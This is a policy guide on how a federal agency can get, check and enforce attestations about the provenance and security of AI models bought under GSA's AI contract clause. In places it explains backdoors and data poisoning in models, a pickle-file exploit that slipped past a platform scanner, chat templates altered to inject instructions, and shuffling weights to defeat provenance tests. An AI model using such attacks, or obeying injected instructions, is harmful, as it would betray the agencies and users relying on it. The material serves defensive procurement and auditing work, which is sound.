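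- R1: verify the "integrity, provenance, and security" of an acquired model before using it. The same goes for acquired datasets, reward models, adaptation layers (small sets of added weights) and configuration parameters.
- R2: scan and thoroughly test acquired models and their components for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use.

B can verify integrity with a signature or hash, and it can test security in part. It can hardly verify provenance, since A has the records. Booth and colleagues ask developers to verify the provenance of their training data only "when known", but they don't make the same exception for an integrator verifying the provenance of a model. B's officer should therefore not sign R1 as written. "B verified the provenance of the model" must be replaced with a statement of what B saw, such as "B received the attestation that A's officer signed on 3 March" or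 "B found no record of where the training data came from."

### Four ways to get a base model

| How B gets the model | What only the developer knows | What B can check | What B can sign | What stays unattested unless the developer signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's interface | The training data, the weights, who could alter them, and which files answer each request | Answers to its own tests, and whether they change over time | The version its contract names, and the dates and results of its tests | Everything about the weights and how the developer made them |
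| Licensed weights | The training data, the filters, and who could reach the training cluster | Hashes, file safety, known kinds of backdoor, descent from public models, behaviour in tests | Each of those checks, plus its own fine-tuning and compression | How the developer built the model |
| Open weights, downloaded free | The same as for licensed weights | The same, and it can read other people's tests of the same file | The same | The same, and B has no contract that lets it ask |
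| Fully open model, with data and code | Whether the published data and code are the ones it used, and who could alter the run | All of the above, plus the training data itself | The above, plus its searches of the published data | That nothing else went into the run |

B can inspect the least when it rents the model, but it is paying A and can make the attestation a condition of the contract. If B licenses the weights, it can inspect them and is still a paying customer, which is the best position for a buyer of a closed model. If B downloads the weights for free, it can inspect them but has no paying relationship with A.

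A fully open model comes closest to making the developer's signature unnecessary. If A published its 40 TB of text, B could download it in under four days over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a poisoning filter handles a million tokens a second on each machine, 100 machines could process all 10 trillion tokens in about 28 hours. B could then attest to its own filtering results, though its filter would miss the same subtle kinds of poison as A's.

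B can also replay part of the training if the developer made the run exactly repeatable, as OPEN-1B's developers did. That run had about 85,000 steps. If a developer had doctored 100 of them, B would have a 69% chance of catching at least one by replaying 1,000 randomly chosen steps, but only a 1.2% chance if the developer had doctored a single step. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and A's model has 70 billion, so B would have to accept a much less capable model to get this kind of evidence.

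### Open models and subcontractors in the GSA clause

GSA's clause for language models distinguishes three kinds of openness, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out:

- A **fully open model** has its architecture, its weights, its code for training and data processing, and its training, validation and testing datasets all available for public inspection.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but the corresponding training code and data are not public.
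- An **open-LLM component** is free and open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.

A developer that publishes its weights and training code but not its data seems to fit neither of the first two definitions. Such releases are common enough that a drafter should not rely on the labels. It is safer to write the order in terms of which of the weights, code and data B could obtain.

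B has to pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data under the contract. GSA's definition of a subcontractor leaves out firms that never handle government data, so developing the model isn't enough to bring A under the clause. The clause covers A in the first row of the table, where B can inspect the least. In the other rows, it covers A only if A also hosts something for B. When B passes the clause down to A, it should also ask for the development attestation, since A's lawyers will already be reviewing the contract.

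The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. "Best efforts" has no settled meaning in American contract law, so B should record what it did and when. In the June draft, GSA required due diligence over developers, operators, integrators and service providers. It now requires more effort over fewer companies. B must also report a material violation within 72 hours.

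Under the June draft, a subcontractor's attestation could replace the passed-down terms. Letson and colleagues warned that this option relied heavily on other companies' statements being accurate and complete. The final clause seems to call for passed-down terms, attestations and B's own diligence records together. This is better for the agency because B's file would then contain more than a subcontractor's attestation.

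### Should the duty follow the data or the model?

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Palantir both objected to GSA's June draft. Nvidia said the draft put duties on publishers who might never receive government data. It argued that open publishers could not meet those duties and would drop out of federal contracting. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that it could meet the standards for models it does not control. Both objections have merit, but if GSA had accepted both in full, no one would be responsible for the model.

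The trade associations mostly took the integrator's side. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of federal suppliers, pointed to a certification in the June draft. Within 30 days of winning the contract, a contractor would have had to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. Model developers typically don't tell their customers this. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability when a developer refused to disclose something or to change its standard terms.

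ACT, a trade group for small software companies, added in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that contractors cannot audit the training decisions behind an open-weight model. Open-source software comes under "as-is" licences, in which the author disclaims responsibility, so a contractor cannot impose new duties on that author. ACT wanted GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers who host nothing. It predicted that otherwise many small developers would stop publishing and agencies would depend more on a few large closed models. Speakers at GSA's listening session in July made the same point about the lack of contracts with developers, according to Alston & Bird.

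GSA largely agreed, but some suppliers remain unhappy. The Alliance for Digital Innovation said several areas could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

The case for requiring the model's developer to attest starts with a risk that GSA raised in June. It asked commenters whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who might change a model to covertly affect the government's data or decisions, while the company holding the contract stayed the same. Nvidia's principle is based on where the agency's documents go, but a developer who never sees those documents can still put a backdoor in a model the agency uses. The trade associations' own evidence also supports requiring the developer to attest, because if integrators can't find out how a model was trained, only its developer can tell the agency.

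The Coalition's safe harbour would need a condition before an agency could copy it into an order for a development attestation. If B escapes liability whenever its supplier, A, refuses to answer, B has a reason to prefer suppliers that refuse. The agency could excuse B for A's refusal only if B discloses it in its bid, so that the agency can weigh that bid against one from a competitor whose supplier did sign.

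ACT's concern about small publishers is a good reason not to require publishers to sign an attestation for every free model. But a publisher could sign one attestation and post it with the weights, where many integrators could use it at no extra cost. A well-funded company that publishes open weights to win customers has some reason to do this, though a graduate student probably doesn't. An agency can decide whether to use the student's model without an attestation.

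### Checking the files

B's first check under PW.4.4 should be whether opening the downloaded file could run malicious code. Many models circulate in formats that use pickle, the standard way to save objects in the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls any function the file names. An attacker can name a function that runs commands on B's server while the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

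The safetensors format avoids this because its files contain no instructions to run. A file holds only a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers themselves. Booth and colleagues mention secure formats only as a low-priority consideration (PW.6.1.C1). An agency should require them, because they take almost no effort to adopt and prevent attacks that rely on running code stored in the model file.

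Scanning is a weaker defence. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had put the harmful instruction at the start of a pickle file and broken the file after it. The scanner failed on the broken file, but Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, so it ran the harmful one before reaching the break.

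A download can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. Publishers often include Python code that the loading program will run if the user allows it. They also include a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation for the model, and an attacker could alter it to add an instruction to every request. B should run code from the download only after its engineers have reviewed it, and its officer can attest to that.

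B should then compare the files with the hashes or signature the publisher provides. Volunteers often repost compressed copies of popular models, which won't match the original publisher's hash. B would do better to download the original and compress it itself.

Finally, B should run its own evaluations on the base model before fine-tuning, using the same documents it will later use to test the assistant. Fine-tuning can have side effects in unrelated areas, and without these results B couldn't tell whether a failure came from the base model or from B's own training.

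### Testing whether one model descends from another

Even a clean, correctly signed file may not be what its publisher claims. A company can fine-tune somebody else's model, rename it and present it as its own. The new file's hash won't match the original's, but researchers have developed statistical tests for whether one model was derived from another.

One kind of provenance test needs only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They compare that figure with how often the suspect model agrees with unrelated models. If a bidder's model agreed with a suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 45%, the gap of 17 percentage points would be nearly eight times its standard error of about 2.2 points.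 A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

In the paper's benchmarks of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the models the test flagged were descendants, and the test found 80–90% of all descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than A's.

The second kind compares the weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. If two developers start from different random weights, unit 5 in one model has no particular connection to unit 5 in the other. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. The tester shuffles one model's units N times, and counts the number k of shuffled versions that resemble the other model at least as closely as the unshuffled one does. The probability of such a close match between independently trained models is then at most

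p = (k + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Tests by Zhu and colleagues identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. A dishonest developer could defeat this version of the tests by shuffling the model's units before release, which wouldn't change any of its answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that withstands shuffling, but it has no exact guarantee on false alarms.

An assessor who compares a model with many candidates needs a stricter threshold. With 40 unrelated candidates and a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison, she would have an 87% chance of at least one false match if the comparisons were independent. To keep the overall rate at 5%, she can require a p of at most 0.125% for each candidate, which takes at least 799 shuffles.

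What she can conclude from the test also depends on how suspicious she was to begin with. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that a bidder's model descends from one particular model. If a test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models, a match raises that chance to about 65%, and no match lowers it to about 2%. A match is a good reason to demand the bidder's training records, but not enough to accuse the bidder of lying.

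These tests need a candidate parent, so they can't detect descent from a private model the assessor can't access. The weight-based tests also don't help identify distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own weights.

### A product that did not name its base

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor launched the model Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in the announcement that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. After a user noticed the base model's name in an identifier from Cursor's service, Cursor confirmed the origin and conceded that it should have named the base from the start. Cursor estimated that its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing used to produce the final model.

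Nothing suggests that the base model was harmful, and building on open weights is ordinary practice. But an agency that had asked "Who made this model?" could have received the answer "Cursor", which is mostly true when measured by computing time. That measure does not show which behaviours survived from the base model. The discovery also depended on luck, because Cursor could easily have chosen a neutral identifier.

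The order should therefore require B to name every model whose weights it started from, and those models' ancestors, back to a training run that began with random weights. If B doesn't know the full ancestry, it should say where its knowledge stops.

### Federal limits on Chinese base models

A base model's origin matters most when the buyer has a rule about it. GSA's March draft was very broad, prohibiting "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. It defined the permitted "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the ban extended to open-source data and research and was among the features that drew heavy criticism. Almost no modern model would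 have passed, since developers everywhere use published research from other countries.

In June GSA replaced the ban with criteria, which Letson and colleagues summarise. Contractors were to favour models from companies that were incorporated in the United States and that no foreign government could compel to disclose information. The core model could not come from an entity under the "direction, influence or control" of an adversary government. Incidental foreign components were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control. A Chinese base model would have had trouble meeting these criteria, because a base model is hardly an incidental component.

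ACT objected that nobody could apply the word "influence" to open-source projects with contributors around the world. It noted that a federal background investigation costs $420 to $5,410 per person, or $420,000 to $5.4 million for a project with 1,000 contributors. Such investigations also don't reliably exclude spies, since some people with clearances have turned out to be spies.

The final clause still has terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors need not pass them down to subcontractors for fully open models or open-LLM components, but Will points out that open-weight models get no such exception. The lack of an exception may matter little for a free download, because its publisher never handles the agency's data and so doesn't appear to be a subcontractor. The terms would then go no further than B, which would have to answer for the origin of a model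 it didn't build. B should ask the contracting officer about this in writing before it bids with a Chinese base model.

Congress was more specific for defense. Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI on defense contracts. A defense order should state whether the restriction covers models fine-tuned or distilled from DeepSeek's, because a bidder could otherwise argue that its renamed version is a different product.

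Two concerns motivate such rules. The first is that a foreign government could obtain the agency's documents. If B runs downloaded weights on its own isolated server, the publisher receives nothing, whatever its nationality. The second is that the model itself could behave badly, which isolation does little to prevent.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published evidence on the second worry in September 2025. It reported that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly harmful requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. The first result is directly relevant to B's assistant because it reads documents that strangers may have written.

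These figures describe one model from 2025, so a buyer shouldn't apply them to every later model from China. They also don't show that anyone planted the weakness. An open-weight model from a US company could be just as easy to hijack, so B should run the same kind of test on whatever base it chooses. Will reports that White House officials said in August they would review only closed models for security risks for now, so open models miss that government scrutiny.

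### What B can sign for a free model

Suppose B builds a second assistant on open weights from Publisher P, with which it has no contract. Its officer could sign something like this, with invented details:

> On 5 March, Integrator B downloaded release 2.0 from Publisher P's page and confirmed that every file matched P's signed manifest in Annex 1. The weights were in the safetensors format, and Integrator B ran no code from the download. On 6 March, it ran backdoor scanner 1.4 on the weights. Annex 2 gives the result and the scanner's detection rates. On 7 March, it compared the weights with the 40 public models in Annex 3 and found one match, the model that P names as the parent. Integrator B has seen no record of P's training data, filters or security, and does not attest to them. It will keep the files and test results for three years after delivery.

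The assessor can repeat every one of these checks without anyone's permission, because the weights are public.

This statement would not satisfy an order that demands a signature from the company that trained the base model. An agency that wants to consider free models needs a second route:

> If no officer of that company will sign, the Contractor shall say so in its bid, list each claim that nobody attests to, and attest to its own checks of the model.

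The agency can then decide for each use. B's own checks may well be enough for an assistant that sorts public comments on an isolated server. But if the assistant summarises evidence in benefit appeals, a subtle slant could harm people and no network control would stop it, so the agency should pay more for a bidder whose model developer signed the attestation.

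## Checking an attestation and acting when it is false or out of date

An agency that pays extra for a signed attestation should check it before relying on it, but officials got little practice at checking attestations with the Common Form. *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (Higgins and Bradley, 2024) told Commerce Department staff how to collect the form for critical software. Staff looked for an existing form in CISA's online repository, asked the vendor for one if they found none, and filled in a questionnaire. If the vendor couldn't attest and no other product would do, the purchase had to wait for a waiver decision from OMB. None of these steps included asking the vendor for records to support its claims.

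### A six-step review

Suppose that in June the agency's reviewer receives this invented attestation from an officer of Developer A:

> To the best of my knowledge, the following statements about Developer A's 70-billion-parameter model are true. Before pretraining, Developer A ran poisoning filter 3.2 on every document it had collected and removed the documents the filter flagged. From 12 January to 3 March, two employees approved every transfer that brought the total data leaving the weights store in 24 hours above 0.5 GB. From 20 to 27 February, Developer A ran backdoor scanner 1.4 on the weights. The weights contain no backdoor. Developer A will keep the supporting records for three years after delivery.

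The attestation has three flaws, which she can find by working through six steps:

1. Confirm which model and version the statement covers. The dates suggest release 1.0, but the officer gave no version number or hash. If B has since installed a release 1.1 of the same size, A or B could present this statement as covering it. The reviewer asks for A's signed manifest and traces the files on B's servers back to it.
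2. Sort each sentence by kind of claim. Running a filter, approving transfers and running a scanner are all process claims. "They contain no backdoor" is a behaviour claim attached to one of them, and no scan can support it. A should replace it with the scanner's result and detection rates.
3. Ask for the record behind a sample of claims. This attestation is short enough to check in full. If 4 claims in a list of 40 were false, a random sample of 10 would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have a 95% chance. If only one were false, the chances would be 25% and 50%, so she should always check the claims the agency relies on most and sample only the rest.
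4. Look for missing exceptions. Fifty days without a single departure from a rule would be unusual. People tend to skip approvals in emergencies, so she asks for A's incident tickets, finds an outage on 9 February, and looks up that day in the transfer log. One employee alone approved a 140 GB backup copy, so the sentence about two approvals is false.
5. Decide on conditions. The backup copy probably did no harm, since A deleted it the next day. The omission is more worrying, because it suggests that nobody compared the sentence with the log before the officer signed. She could give A 30 days to check every sentence again and sign a corrected version, and limit the assistant to public documents until it arrives.
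6. Set renewal dates. The claim about the filter describes a finished act and stays true of those weights. The scan result loses value as scanners improve, so she might require a new scan every year. The claim about transfers ends on 3 March, and the agency needs another one for any later period it cares about. New weights need a new attestation whatever the date.

*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that audit findings lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them no longer holds. The reviewer can apply this to the attestation by writing the assumption behind each claim next to it. For the scan, the assumption would be that B still runs the scanned weights or has scanned its own version.

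GSA's clause helps with the third step. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The reviewer can therefore repeat many of B's tests. The clause doesn't help the reviewer check A's filter or approvals, because no test of the assistant can show what happened in January.

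### Practices a company cannot attest to

An honest company may be unable to sign every claim, and CISA provided for this in the instructions to the Common Form. An agency could still use the software if the producer identified the practices it could not attest to, documented what it was doing about the resulting risks, and submitted a plan of action and milestones, which is a dated list of fixes. The agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver, but that requirement ended when OMB rescinded the memoranda behind the form.

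This route is worth copying into an order for a model, and it works well for gaps in current practice. For example, a developer could promise that by 1 August its weights store will block any large transfer with fewer than two approvals. On 2 August, an assessor can test this by attempting a large transfer with only one approval.

A can't fill a gap in the history of a finished training run, such as missing records of where 300 million documents came from. It can only retrain without those documents or leave them out of the next release. If the agency accepts release 1.0 anyway, the plan should describe the gap as permanent and list the precautions B will take instead. Otherwise A would have to extend the same deadline every year for an impossible fix.

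### Notices when something changes

In the Common Form, software producers promise to notify agencies if the attested practices lapse. The 2023 draft extended this promise to "all impacted agencies". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form* reports that software producers objected, and CISA limited the duty to agencies that had received the form directly from the company.

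The promise has no deadline. It also doesn't cover an attestation that was already false when signed, which is a likely error with models. If A discovers in August that its filter skipped one storage drive in January, the attestation was false from the day the officer signed it, but the promise doesn't apply because A hasn't stopped doing anything.

GSA's clause does have deadlines. The table combines the 72-hour rule from *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* with the terms Zava describes.

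| Event | What B owes the agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notice to the contracting officer | 72 hours |
| A material change that makes answers worse or less truthful, or weakens safeguards | Notice of the change, its purpose, how B evaluated it and the harm B found | Seven calendar days after B identifies it |
| B replaces or withdraws a model | Reasonable efforts to provide the new model alongside the old one | At least 30 days of overlap for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
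| B's own supplier withdraws a model | Notice, and best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available | Five business days after B hears from the supplier |

The seven days start when B identifies the change. If B tests the assistant once a month, a change could go unreported for 37 days, during which the agency would send more than a million requests. The order should therefore state how often B has to test.

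A false statement about A's training might not trigger any of these deadlines, because the clause is mostly about data handling and how the assistant performs. The agency can add a term for it:

> If the Contractor learns that a statement in an attestation was untrue when signed, or has become untrue, it shall notify the contracting officer within 72 hours and deliver a corrected attestation within 30 days. The Contractor shall require the developer of the base model to notify it of any such error within 72 hours of discovering it.

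Without the second sentence, A could know about the skipped drive for months before B's 72 hours began.

### Suspension and the cost of leaving

The agency's quickest remedy is to stop using the assistant. Under the final clause, as Will reports, it may suspend use "at any time". In the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, so it can suspend use before it investigates. It will hesitate if its staff can't work without the assistant, so it should plan a fallback before it signs the order.

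Ending the contract may cost the agency money even when B is at fault. If the agency terminates for cause, GSA caps B's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, B would pay at most $500,000. If removing the assistant cost $700,000, the agency would have to pay the other $200,000.

GSA's June draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A buyer should check whether its own contract includes that step. The step would let B correct an omitted exception, but not a poisoned training run that A finished months ago.

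One of the clause's closing terms could destroy evidence. Unless the agency directs otherwise in writing, B must permanently delete government data and custom work when the contract ends. Zava notes that this requirement expressly covers fine-tuned weights. If the agency suspects a false attestation, it should direct B in writing to keep the weights before the contract ends, because an investigator would need them to repeat any test.

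### Three laws on false statements

Two federal laws and one California law could apply to a false attestation.

| Law | What someone has to prove | Consequence | Does it apply to Developer A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | A knowing and wilful false statement on a material point in a federal matter | A fine and up to five years in prison | Yes, and to the officer personally |
| False Claims Act | A false claim for payment, or a false statement material to one, made knowingly, recklessly or in deliberate ignorance | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim | Probably, if its statement helped B get paid |
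| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers | No |

The False Claims Act is the greatest risk for most companies because it covers reckless false statements, and recklessness is much easier to prove than a wilful lie. It can apply to A even though A has no federal contract, because it covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. If a court decided that the agency had lost the full $2 million it paid B, the damages could reach three times that amount, or $6 million.

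SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A's run used about 4% of that. Even for developers above the threshold, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A false claim about an ordinary poisoning filter might not be covered by the law unless the claim concerned catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework.

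### Recent settlements

The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses* calls the False Claims Act a staple of federal cases against contractors with poor cybersecurity. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* announced that Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, had agreed to the settlement in July 2025. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate security programme, and falsely claimed that the software met ISO and NIST standards. No court decided whether the allegations were true. The former Illumina director who brought the lawsuit received $1.9 million of the settlement.

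Two smaller settlements from 2025 concerned the scores that defense contractors report for how well they meet a NIST security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP reported 104. The Justice Department alleged that an outside consultant later put the score at −142, and that the company left the old figure in place for almost a year, until after it received a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 over a reported score of 98. The department alleged that this score described a "fictitious" computing environment, not any system that would hold the protected data. The Georgia Tech case resembles one in which a developer's attestation is accurate about one set of model weights but the agency uses another.

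The government did not have to prove these allegations in court, so they are weak evidence of how a contested case would end. Still, *AI Supply Chain and Security*, from the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady run of such settlements throughout 2025 and predicts that the security rules for defense AI will become "prime targets" too.

The case of Illumina's former director also shows how a false claim might come to light when an assessor can't detect it. An outsider would struggle to find out whether A secretly trained on other data, but several of A's engineers would know. Whistleblowers generally receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, so those engineers would have a financial reason to report the false claim.

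### Vague claims and over-broad claims

If A's officer signed a statement that A's protection of the weights was "risk-proportionate", a prosecutor would have to establish what the phrase meant before showing that the statement was false. The officer could reply that A had weighed the risks and judged its measures sufficient. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the grocery company SuperValu, that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. An email in which the officer called the measures inadequate could therefore badly damage that defence.

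An over-broad claim has the opposite problem, because anyone who finds a working trigger can prove that "they contain no backdoor" is false. The dispute would then be about the officer's state of mind. The words "to the best of my knowledge" protect a signatory who asked the right people and received a wrong answer. They offer much less protection to one who never asked, or who knew that no scan could support the claim. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) advises companies to ensure that their statements about cybersecurity compliance are accurate, which is hardest when a statement covers everything.

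The agency can weaken a later case by continuing to pay after it learns of an error. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Escobar*, a false statement has to be material to the government's decision to pay, and continuing to pay in full despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. If the reviewer discovers the missing exception and the agency pays B's next invoice without comment, A's lawyers will cite that payment. The reviewer should write to B about the error promptly, and the order should list in advance the claims that the agency treats as conditions of payment.

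### Whether signing changes what companies do

When OMB ended the mandatory form, it said the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". SAFECode, an industry group for software security, replied that its members had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". It argued that a company with a mature security programme already produces the records, and that the form only required a statement. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too little of the SSDF. It expected separate requirements from each agency to waste more time than the single form had.

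Neither gave any measurements. CISA's estimate of three hours and twenty minutes per form seems a small burden, but it excludes the work of adopting the practices and leaves an officer little time to check that they are actually in place.

OMB and SAFECode may both be right, but about different companies. Signing cost little for a company that already followed every practice, and it probably changed very little there. The form would have been expensive for a company that had to buy new tools and separate its networks before it could sign, but it could also have improved that company's security. Low costs for companies that already followed the practices are therefore poor evidence that the form worked.

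Experience in defense contracting suggests that a promise without checks isn't enough. A contract clause required contractors to protect sensitive military data, and the defense department mostly took their word that they were doing so. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The review didn't compare them with similar companies that had made no such promise, so the clause may still have helped somewhat.

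To measure the effect of the Common Form, a researcher would need to compare suppliers that had to sign it with similar ones that didn't, for instance on how fast they fixed known flaws before and after 2024. The rules now vary by agency, so researchers could compare suppliers under different rules, although many suppliers sell to several agencies and use the same practices for all of them.

For models, the best argument that attestation would change conduct is that advance notice would prompt developers to keep records from the start. A has to publish a dataset's root before pretraining and log its filtering as it happens. If A knows in December that its officer will have to sign an attestation in March, it has a reason to start those records in time. This effect is plausible but unproven, and it depends on buyers publishing the attestation's text before the training run starts.

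### Levels of assurance

A buyer can't tell from a signature alone how much checking took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most capable models and the companies that build them. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
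|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model through an interface; the company's own statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
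| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of training | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

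The difference between the first two levels matters most to a buyer in 2026. At AAL-1, the auditors accept the company's own attestations about how it trained the model. If A's officer signs that A filtered every document and an AAL-1 auditor repeats this in a report, both documents rely on A's word. The agency needs at least an AAL-2 audit for claims about training, because at that level the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also check that the model they examined is the one in use. A customer of a company that signed the White House Accord could ask which level the company's new auditor is working to.

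The levels describe whole audits, but an agency could apply the same idea to each claim in an attestation. The claim about two approvals might carry the note "assessor read the full transfer log", and the claim that A used no other data might carry "A's statement, four segments replayed". Such notes would keep the agency from assuming that an assessor had checked both claims equally thoroughly.

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, A's pretraining run cost about $5.8 million. An AAL-1 audit would add 5–10% to that, and an AAL-2 audit at least 17%. No agency would pay that much to check one $2 million order, but A could spread the cost over all its customers, since they can share one audit of release 1.0. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audits into procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense. For an assistant that sorts public comments,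 the six-step review is probably enough.
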